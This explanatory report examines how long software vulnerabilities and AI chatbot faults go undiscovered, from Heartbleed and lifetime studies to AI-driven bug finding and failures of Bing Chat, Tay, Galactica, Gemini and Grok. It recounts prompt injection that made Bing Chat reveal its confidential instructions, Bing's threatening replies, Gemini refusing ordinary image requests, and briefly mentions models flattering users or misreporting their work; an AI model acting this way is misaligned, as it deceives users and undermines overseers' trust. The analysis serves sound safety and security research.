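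Sources give three different dates for Codenomicon's discovery of Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues give 2 April, Codenomicon gives 3 April, and the Slashdot summary gives 23:30 on 3 April in California. The best evidence comes from Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI), which received Codenomicon's report. Writing for the centre in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Eronen (2014) said that, as far as he knew, the discovery was at about 09:30 Finnish time on 3 April. He put the report to the centre at about 14:30 the same day. Since 09:30 in Finland was 23:30 on 2 April in California, the first two dates are both right, in different time zones, and the Slashdot summary gives the right hour but is one day late.

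The second discovery probably brought the announcement forward. In the same mailing-list discussion, Danen (2014), of the software company Red Hat, passed on a timeline that set a coordinated announcement for 9 April. NCSC-FI told OpenSSL about Codenomicon's finding on the afternoon of 7 April, and Durumeric and colleagues report that OpenSSL decided to release the fix after learning that two groups had found the flaw. News of the flaw had already spread by then. CloudFlare, which delivers web pages for other companies, had patched its systems on 31 March. Danen wrote that OpenSSL had not told CloudFlare about the flaw and that it was unclear who had.

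### Why two years of use did not reveal it

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. That is a large share, but many accounts exaggerate it by describing Heartbleed as affecting almost the whole web. Codenomicon pointed out that Apache and nginx, the two most notable web servers using OpenSSL, had a combined market share of over 66%, but some of those servers ran older versions of OpenSSL without the flaw or had the heartbeat switched off.

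In the waiting-time formula T = 1/(n × p × q), a huge number of exposures, n, shortens the wait only if p and q are above zero. For Heartbleed, both were close to zero. Ordinary programs calculate the length of their own messages correctly, so normal connections never triggered the flaw, and most connections didn't use the heartbeat at all. If someone sent a false length, the server kept working and, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, recorded nothing abnormal in its logs. A user whose password leaked this way would have had no reason to suspect OpenSSL.

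Someone therefore had to look for the flaw, and very few people did. Schneier thought the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect, but "no one took the time to review the code after its release", even though thousands of large companies relied on it. Robin Seggelmann, the student who had written the code, also said in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) that too few people were scrutinising the library. Codenomicon's engineers came across the flaw while improving a product that automatically tests other software for weaknesses.

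Two teams found the flaw within about 13 days of each other, after two years in which apparently nobody had. If independent discoveries arrived at random, once every two years on average, the chance of a second within 13 days of the first would be about 2%. The discoveries likely came so close together because researchers had started paying more attention to this kind of software. Apple had patched a serious flaw in its own TLS code that February, and Codenomicon's new testing feature could detect that flaw too. But this is only one case, and the timing could be a coincidence.

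Someone may also have found Heartbleed earlier and kept quiet. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* mentions a Bloomberg report that the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied. It also mentions evidence from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, of a possible attack in November 2013. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded internet traffic from four sites and found no attacks before the announcement, though attempts began within a day of it. According to BetaNews' *Heartbleed bug not exploited before disclosure* (2014), the full recordings covered November 2013 to April 2014. They are decent evidence against widespread attacks in those months, but cannot rule out a few careful ones, and they don't cover the flaw's first twenty months.

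### Tracing a fix back to the mistake

Heartbleed's history is known in unusual detail. To measure vulnerability lifetimes for thousands of flaws, researchers use version control systems such as Git, which store every change to a program, called a commit, with its date. They start from a public list of flaws, each identified by a CVE number, and find the commit that fixed each one. The "git blame" command then shows which earlier commit last changed each line that the fix altered. A flaw's lifetime is the time between the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it.

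The last person to change a faulty line may not have introduced the flaw. If someone renames a variable in that line, the flaw will appear to date from the renaming. Fixes that only add lines are also hard to date, because the new lines have no history to trace, and programmers repair a missing check by adding lines. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson ignored such fixes, which were 22.8% of their commits. When the lines in one of the remaining fixes pointed to several earlier commits, they chose the most recent, so that their results would be lower bounds on how long the flaws had existed.

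Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tried to estimate the actual lifetime in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They also traced the lines on either side of newly added code, then averaged the dates of the earlier commits, weighting each by how many times the tracing led to it. For example, if a fix made in 2016 led three times to a commit from 2010 and once to a commit from 2014, the weighted average would be 2011, giving a lifetime of five years. Li and Paxson's rule would choose 2014 and give two years.

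Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or researchers had already identified. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated it by 347 days on average, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117. Its errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so its estimate for any single flaw is close to useless. But errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a big sample, so the average for 100 flaws should be within about 176 days of the true value.

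### Four years on average, with large differences

Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their method to 11 large open-source projects, mostly written in the programming languages C and C++. The table shows five of them. Chromium is the basis of Google's Chrome browser, the Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and tcpdump is a tool for inspecting network traffic.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
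|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Heartbleed spent 828 days in the code, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL. By that library's standards, people found it quickly.

The age of the code explains some of these differences, but the number of users does not, since OpenSSL and Chromium both have enormous numbers of them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the average age of a project's code. When developers keep rewriting a program, an old flaw has fewer places to survive. But vulnerable code was younger than code in general, which suggests that looking for flaws also shortens their lifetimes.

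Across all the projects, lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each day, however long it had already survived. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is about 22% a year. A tenth of the flaws lasted less than 188 days and another tenth more than 3,520 days (9.6 years). Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the exponential a satisfactory description of single projects too, but this is doubtful for OpenSSL and tcpdump, where the median lifetime is almost equal to the mean. In an exponential distribution, the median is about 69% of the mean.

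Li and Paxson studied 682 projects, many of them much smaller, and got lower figures. In half the projects, the median lifetime was more than 438 days, and a third of all flaws had lasted more than three years. Some of the gap is due to their cautious method. They found no meaningful relationship between a flaw's severity and its lifetime (a correlation of −0.06). A more serious drug reaction is often easier to notice, but a security flaw that nobody has triggered has no visible effects, however much damage it could do.

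Li and Paxson did find that the median differed by kind of flaw. It was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data. They suggested that web flaws come to light sooner partly because thousands of visitors use the sites. If so, mass use helps expose flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues disagreed. In their data, the differences disappeared when they compared flaws within Chromium, Firefox or the Linux kernel, so the apparent effect came from some projects having more of one kind of flaw. But SQL injection is mainly a problem for websites, and none of those three programs is a website, so the comparison does not really test Li and Paxson's suggestion.

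Better tools for finding flaws had little effect on average vulnerability lifetimes. From about 2016, open-source developers widely used modern fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to other software to make it fail. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to rise briefly, as the fuzzers turned up old flaws, and then fall. They saw neither change in the Linux kernel. Of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins, four were in the kernel and had each lasted about 5,000 days. A fuzzer found two of these four in code for USB devices that other researchers had been fuzzing for years. A new technique can apparently find flaws that earlier ones missed, even in code considered well tested. The data may understate the effect of fuzzers, because developers often fix, before the next release, the flaws that fuzzers find, and most of those flaws never receive a CVE number.

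The newest figures come from Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*. They used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can include flaws that have not yet been fixed. The median time from when a flaw was introduced to when it was fixed was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. Like Li and Paxson, they found that severity made practically no difference to that time.

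The two studies are not comparable enough to show that Linux flaws now last longer. Linux developers maintain several versions of the kernel at once, called branches. Przymus and colleagues counted each flaw once for every affected release in their data, which gave 32,857 observations from at most 6,464 flaws. The median lifetime was 7.3 years in the oldest branch and 3.0 years in the newest. Przymus and colleagues interpret this as newer kernels getting fixes sooner, but an old branch consists mostly of old code, so a flaw fixed there today is likely to be old. The kernel's developers also began issuing their own CVE numbers in 2024, and they give one to almost any fix for a weakness, so the two studies cover different kinds of flaw.

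The records also go back only to April 2005, when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, moved the kernel to Git without its earlier history. Many flaws trace back to the first Git commit, and some of them must be older than it. The longest lifetime in every branch is 7,396 days, which is how old a flaw fixed in July 2025 would appear to be if it were dated to that commit.

### Flaws that somebody already knows about

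All of these studies measure the time until a flaw is fixed, but the first person to find a flaw may not want it fixed. Intelligence agencies, criminals and the companies that supply them look for flaws to exploit. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained data on about 200 flaws that a private group had found and written programs to exploit. The flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection each year.

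RAND's average of 6.9 years is measured from when the private group found each flaw, not from the software's release. If a company releases a faulty program in 2000, the group finds the flaw in 2004 and the public learns of it in 2011, the discovery latency is 11 years, but only seven by RAND's measure. Heartbleed lasted 17 days from its first known discovery. RAND's average therefore cannot be compared directly with the four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, and the flaws in RAND's collection must have been in the software for longer than 6.9 years on average.

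RAND's two figures are not consistent with a single constant rate either. If outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. Ablon and Bogart calculated the lifetime and the annual rate by different methods, and neither can be used in place of the other.

*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimates that 15–20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, roughly three times RAND's figure. A flaw is rediscovered when a second party independently finds it after someone else already has. Herr and colleagues examined more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chromium, OpenSSL and Android, and looked for cases in which different people had reported the same one.

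The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues started from flaws that people had reported to developers, in popular programs that many researchers were examining, often with similar tools. RAND's private group consisted of professionals looking for flaws that would stay useful, and they had an interest in choosing ones that others would miss. The studies also count different events. Herr and colleagues count a second report to the developers as a rediscovery, even if it is never made public. Ablon and Bogart could count an outside discovery only once someone had disclosed it, so if two intelligence agencies hold the same flaw and neither tells anyone, the rediscovery is missing from RAND's data. The true rate for flaws like RAND's is probably higher than 5.7%, by an unknown amount.

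### The flaws nobody has found

Researchers can measure the lifetime of a flaw only after someone has found it, so the averages leave out every flaw still hidden in the code. The median of 4.2 years for drug safety events likewise left out harms that were still unknown. Survival analysis can account for known flaws that are still unfixed, but not for undiscovered ones.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security an unusually high priority, for seven and a half years from a version released in May 1998. It traced 87 of the flaws reported in that time to code already present in that first version. The median time from the version's release to the report or repair of one of these flaws was 961 days, or 2.6 years. This is a lower bound, as Ozment and Schechter note, because some of the code was older than the 1998 release and more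 flaws had yet to be found.

People found fewer of the old flaws as time went on, 58 in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. From this decline, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of them by the end. If so, there were about 129 in total, and about 42 were still hidden. At the pace of the second half, people would have found half of the 129 after roughly four and a half years. Including the estimated hidden flaws therefore raises the median from 2.6 years to about 4.5, although this result depends on the statistical model behind the 67.6%.

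A mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws would produce this kind of slowdown. For example, a program might be released with 100 flaws, of which 60 are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each year, people find half of the remaining easy flaws and 5% of the remaining hard ones. The last column of the table assumes that discoveries fall, on average, in the middle of each year.

| Years since release | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Still hidden | Average lifetime of flaws found so far |
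|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 68 | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 58 | 9 | 33 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 60 | 16 | 24 | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 60 | 26 | 14 | 3.5 years |

People find 32 flaws in the first year but only about one in the tenth, when almost all the easy ones are gone. After five years, the average lifetime of the flaws found so far is 1.5 years. The true average for all 100 flaws is 8.7 years, because some take decades to find. The measured average rises as the program ages, even though the flaws and the people looking for them stay the same. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar rise of about 43 days a year, but the programs they followed kept gaining new code and new flaws.

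The exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted is some evidence against a mixture of easy and hard-to-find flaws, because it is consistent with all of a project's flaws being equally hard to find. Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential to the OpenBSD flaws, and in the model that did fit, discoveries become steadily rarer. The two results need not conflict, because Ozment and Schechter followed one fixed body of code as its flaws ran out, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues combined flaws of all ages from programs that were still growing. Neither study could settle the matter, because that would require data on flaws nobody has found.

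A mixture of easy and hard flaws would also help to explain why RAND's rate of rediscovery is so much lower than that of Herr and colleagues. In the invented example, 30 of the 32 flaws found in the first year are easy. If the developers left all 32 unfixed, other people would independently find about 47% of them within another year. Of the 33 flaws still hidden after five years, about 31 are hard, and people would find only about 8% of the 33 in the following year. A flaw that a private group has kept secret for five years is more likely to be a hard one, since someone else would probably have found an easy one by then.

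## A 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the arrival of AI search

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a flaw in OpenBSD dating from 1998. It said the model had found thousands of other serious flaws within weeks, many of them ten or twenty years old. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, decades of human searching would have left behind flaws like these.

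### A thousand runs for under $20,000

The flaw was in the code that handles acknowledgements, the messages that tell a sender which data have arrived. As Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), OpenBSD failed to check one of the numbers in these messages. An attacker could choose that number to cause an arithmetic error and repeatedly crash the machine over a network. Like Heartbleed, this was a latent flaw. Genuine messages never contain a number that triggers it, so 27 years of ordinary use had almost no chance of revealing it.

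Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, gave the model a program's source code on an isolated machine, with a short request to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, picks out places where it might fail and runs the program to check. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it. The researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and started with the highest-rated files. Each run focused on a different file so that the model would not find the same flaw hundreds of times.

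The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 1998 flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, prefer to divide the cost of the whole search by the number of findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $417 to $833, excluding the labor of checking the findings and writing the fixes.

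All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells AI models. OpenBSD has since fixed the flaw, which suggests that its developers accepted it as real, but the fix does not confirm what the search cost or how little help the model had. Across 198 reports, security contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of language models in vulnerability research, that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos findings they assessed, but this figure also comes from Anthropic's publications.

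It is less clear which earlier searches missed the flaw, because Carlini and colleagues do not name any audit or test that covered the faulty lines. VentureBeat, a technology news site, says that auditors reviewed OpenBSD's code and fuzzers ran against it during those years. Ozment and Schechter had estimated that about 42 flaws from OpenBSD's May 1998 release were still hidden in late 2005. This flaw may have been one of them, but Carlini and colleagues give only the year the code was added, not whether it was in that release.

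They make a stronger claim about a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video. They write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since 2010, even though researchers have published whole papers on fuzzing such libraries. Only a video frame divided into far more pieces than any real one triggers the flaw. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

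### What a flaw's age measures

The OpenBSD case is good evidence that a flaw's age at discovery does not show how long discovery must take. The code had been public all along, and once someone searched it with a suitable tool, finding the flaw took weeks at most. That tool did not exist in 1999, but a sufficiently careful reader could have found the missing check then. The flaw's age seems to reflect how poor the search was.

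The first half is weaker because some flaws last a long time by luck, and Carlini and colleagues singled out this one as the oldest of the thousands they had found. Before AI search, Alexopoulos and colleagues measured a discovery rate of about 22% a year. At that rate, roughly one flaw in 700 would go undiscovered for 27 years. Among several thousand flaws in old programs, a few that old would not be surprising, even if people had been searching steadily the whole time.

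Pesoli and colleagues object to treating a flaw's age as a measure of anything important. In their example, a twenty-year-old mistake in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old one that lets an attacker corrupt memory remotely. Age also doesn't show that a flaw was hard to find, since perhaps nobody looked. They are right that age alone is weak evidence, but it is better evidence of difficulty when competent people have searched the code and missed the flaw. The FFmpeg flaw is therefore better evidence of difficulty than the OpenBSD one, if Anthropic's account of the earlier testing is accurate. Attackers could easily reach the OpenBSD flaw, but it let them crash machines, not take them over.

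They also object that someone may have already known about an old flaw. Intelligence contractors, brokers and private laboratories have searched mature programs for more than two decades, and they don't publish what they find. If one of them had found the OpenBSD flaw after seven years, the search would have taken only those seven years, and the flaw would have been kept secret for the other twenty. There is no evidence that this happened, and a flaw that only crashes machines is less worth keeping secret, since the highest prices that Pesoli and colleagues cite are for working ways into a device. But any old flaw could have been found earlier and kept secret, so a flaw's age can overstate how long it took to discover.

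### Thirteen firms with early access

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. There were roughly 50 of them at first, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. This made it possible to compare firms that had the model with firms that did not.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in the programme, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk counted the flaws each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six months after, then subtracted the change among the Chinese firms from the change among the firms with access. The difference is the effect of access if disclosures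 by both groups would have grown by the same percentage without it.

Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms. The average firm with access disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase amounts to about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which is some evidence that the groups were not already diverging.

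The estimate is much smaller, about 40%, when the comparison group is 26 large firms from outside China. But that comparison has to stop in May 2026, because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Chinese firms have their own AI tools, so Mosk's estimate measures the effect of having this model instead of weaker ones.

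Mosk thinks the firms were publishing newly found flaws, not a backlog they already knew about, because the median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Publishing an old backlog would have made that time longer. The number of flaws that the average firm found internally rose from about 4 a month to 32, as one would expect if the model was finding them. Outside researchers, who had no access to the model, shifted their attention to other companies' products. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

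Attackers exploited the same number of these firms' flaws as before. If they had already been using many of the flaws that Mythos found, that number should have risen as the firms disclosed them. This is some evidence against the idea that the old flaws were widely known in private, but the count leaves out any flaw that someone knew about and didn't use, or used without leaving a trace.

Most of the flaws the model found are not yet public. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The discovery latency of most of those flaws is therefore still growing.

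### Why the average age rises first

Lbath and colleagues found that the total number of new public CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list any tool, so AI's true share could be much larger. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

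Among severe flaws of known age, the monthly number disclosed that were at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level between July and October 2026. Most of this increase came from the overall rise in disclosures, but the share of old flaws also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the flaws' ages might wrongly conclude that discovery was getting slower.

An invented example with five flaws shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose that a powerful new search tool arrives in 2026.

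| Flaw | Introduced | Found without the tool | Age when found | Found with the tool | Age when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 2040 | 40 | 2026 | 26 |
| B | 2008 | 2036 | 28 | 2026 | 18 |
| C | 2022 | 2026 | 4 | 2026 | 4 |
| D | 2024 | 2026 | 2 | 2026 | 2 |
| E | 2027 | 2031 | 4 | 2028 | 1 |

Without the tool, people find only C and D in 2026, and the average age of those flaws is three years. With it, they find A, B, C and D, and the average age is 12.5 years. The average is higher even though the tool delays no discovery and lets people find A 14 years earlier and B 10 years earlier. Across all five flaws, the average age at discovery falls from 15.6 years to 10.2. By 2028 the old flaws have all been found, and the only one left to find is a year old.

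The average age jumps in this example because the old methods were much worse at finding A and B than at finding the others. Suppose instead that a program gains flaws at a steady rate and that every flaw has the same chance of discovery each year. The flaws still hidden would be as old, on average, as the ones people were already finding. A faster search would find more flaws, but their average age would stay the same at first and then fall. The growing share of old flaws is therefore a reason to think that programs contain some flaws that are easy to find and some that are hard. Studies from before AI search had not settled whether they do.

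It is not a strong reason, because searchers may simply have turned their new tools on old code. Lbath and colleagues also know the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but of only 2–3% of those elsewhere. Mosk's data don't show the same pattern. Flaws present in an unusually large number of product versions, a rough stand-in for old flaws, rose by about 79% in that data, somewhat less than disclosures in general. The margins of error are wide enough that the true increases could be the same.

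### The wait for a fix

Finding a flaw sooner makes it public sooner only if the steps after discovery don't slow down. Finders commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to vendors, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For Google's Chrome browser, the median for outside reports was 50 days in 2020–2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For Chrome reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

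Lbath and colleagues conclude that the time to fix has not changed noticeably overall. Mosk also found no slowdown among the firms with access. But a median just below a 120-day limit may reflect the limit more than how quickly vendors could work. The latest quarter's figure was 148 days, above the limit and the highest of any quarter, although it is based on only 28 fixed cases from six weeks.

These medians also leave out every report that nobody has fixed, so a large backlog does not affect them until someone deals with it. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 reports that Anthropic had sent after review by an outside firm, and 5% of the 3,216 it had sent directly. They had fixed 82 of the 87 reports from Big Sleep, a Google system that submits far fewer. The programmes differ in what they search and how recently they reported it, and bulk reports already had low fix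 rates before AI search.

Waiting 100 days for a fix was a small part of a flaw's lifetime when flaws lasted about 1,500 days on average, but it would be most of that lifetime if finding the flaw took a month.

### Searching a model instead of a program

Automated search might also find faults in AI models faster, but programs are much easier to search. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. Even in code, people still have to decide whether a confirmed error matters. All 112 reports that an earlier Claude model produced about Firefox described real bugs, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that only 22 counted as vulnerabilities.

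When a language model flatters its users or misreports what it did, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together rather than from any one line of code. An automated auditor can question the model or read its past conversations, but something has to judge whether an answer is bad, usually another model. Mosk's results offer some encouragement, because discoveries of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose by about 105% among the firms with access, nearly as much as the 128% for flaws that a test can confirm. But a programmer generally knows who is supposed to have permission, whereas nobody has written down everything that a chatbot should not do.

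Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to software. A programmer can rerun the input that crashed a program and see whether it crashes again. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and its developer retrains it. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and the result would cover only the kinds of question tried. Methods like that of Angell and colleagues need far fewer samples, but only for a fault that somebody has already described.

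The automated audit by Williams and colleagues (2026) is a more direct attempt at discovery, because it searches replayed conversations for faults that nobody has named. Its main result is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran that test. Pesoli and colleagues warn that, in software, finding a known flaw again is a useful check on a tool but is weak evidence of how long the tool would take to find a new one. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Mythos Preview on programs whose remaining flaws nobody had reported. The equivalent for an audit would be to find, before release, a fault that the model's developers did not know about, and to persuade them that it was a fault.

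## Bing Chat and other chatbot failures found within days

Users of Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, noticed that something was wrong with it without an automated audit. Within a week of the launch they were posting its rude and threatening replies, and within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions. But similar replies had appeared in a limited test in India almost eleven weeks before the launch, and hardly anyone had noticed.

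### Ten days in February

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to open it to millions of people in the following weeks. The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI.

The first fault to become public was that the chatbot could be made to reveal its instructions, the text Microsoft gave the model to tell it how to behave. One instruction was not to disclose its codename, Sydney. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the model to print the whole text by prompt injection, which means writing a message that overrides the developer's instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did the same a day later by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) dates the first press report, by the technology site Ars Technica, to 10 February. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot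 Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, has the same date.

Reports of hostile replies came a few days later, as people on the waiting list began to get access. On 12 February a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, accused the user of being unreasonable and asked for an apology. On 14 February Ars Technica reported the chatbot's hostile response to the site's article on the leak. The programmer Simon Willison collected the Avatar exchange and several others on 15 February (Willison (2023), in *Bing*).

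That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him. The newspaper published his account on 16 February and put it on the front page. His account made the fault famous, but other users had already found it. In The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), Roose explains that he started the conversation because he had seen their screenshots. A week earlier he had tested the new Bing and liked it so much that it replaced Google as his favourite search engine, he writes in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Presumably he had been using it to search the web, and the fault seldom appeared in short searches.

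Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the chatbot's erratic answers to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to imitate the user's tone. The company thought most people would never run into the problem. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) covered the post on 16 February and listed new examples, including the chatbot's claim that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams.

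Microsoft then limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). The limits had little effect on ordinary users, since a second Microsoft post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that the vast majority found their answers within five questions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 four days later.

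The limit kept people out of the long conversations in which the model went wrong, but it did not repair the model. Because the model ran on Microsoft's servers, the company could impose the limit on everyone in a day, without first working out exactly what was wrong.

### The complaint from India

On 20 February 2023 Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney. According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the user had threatened to report the chatbot's behaviour, and it had answered that nobody would listen. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found a similar complaint from 5 December.

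Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they probably were. A hoaxer in November would have had to guess how a little-known chatbot would behave in February and post the guess on a Microsoft-run forum. The forum has since closed, but Willison (2023) notes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that an archived copy of the thread survives.

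Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. A customer service representative had replied to a forum post, but she did not understand it and asked whether it was about a Bing issue.

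How long the discovery took therefore depends on what counts as a release. The first press report of hostile replies came 7 days after the public launch, but 83 days after the first known complaint about the test version. The true delay was longer if the test version had been misbehaving before anyone complained, but nobody outside Microsoft knows when that started. The company referred to earlier models, so the fault may not have been exactly the same. Anyone could read the complaint on the forum from 23 November, but even Microsoft's representative could not interpret it, so the failure was hardly public knowledge at that point.

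The longer figure is better for judging the argument from mass use. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", and Yusuf Mehdi, another executive, told NPR much the same. They may be right about laboratories, although critics in the NPR report thought more testing could have caught the problem. But Microsoft did not need a million testers to find it, because a small trial had produced a clear description of the fault 76 days before launch. Nobody who could have acted on that description read it.

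The user in India noticed the fault, attributed it to the chatbot and kept the replies, completing the first three of the four steps from an occurrence to a report. The fourth step failed because the user's post did not reach anyone who understood it. The post also appeared a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few journalists were looking for stories about chatbots. By February, a similar post could attract a very large audience.

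### Four other failures

Microsoft had already had a faster failure with Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) apologised for the chatbot in the week it launched. Marcus dates the launch to 23 March 2016 and the withdrawal to 16 hours later, by which time Tay had sent over 96,000 tweets, some of them racist. Many of the worst tweets repeated what users had told Tay to repeat. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had had more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Xiaoice's record was a poor guide to how Tay would behave because some Twitter users were determined to make Tay say something offensive.

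Galactica, Meta's language model for scientists, lasted slightly longer. It launched on 15 November 2022, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022). The copy of that article in the AI Incident Database adds that scientists were sharing biased and incorrect results within hours, including a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. On 17 November, the developers announced that they had paused the demonstration, in a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). The headline's three days include both the first and the last.

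Failures in Google's Gemini took longer to find. In February 2024 users complained that it refused to generate pictures of white people and gave historically white figures other ethnicities. Quartz reported that Google had apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, about two weeks after a wider release. If some people could use the image feature before that release, the delay was longer.

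In July 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had improved Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. By Tuesday of the next week Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", and on Wednesday Musk said that xAI was dealing with the problem. The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* reports that shortly before the posts, someone had added an instruction to Grok's code repository not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the instruction, but the cause of the posts remains uncertain.

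| Product | Launch or change | First public report | Corrective action | Days to report | Days to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
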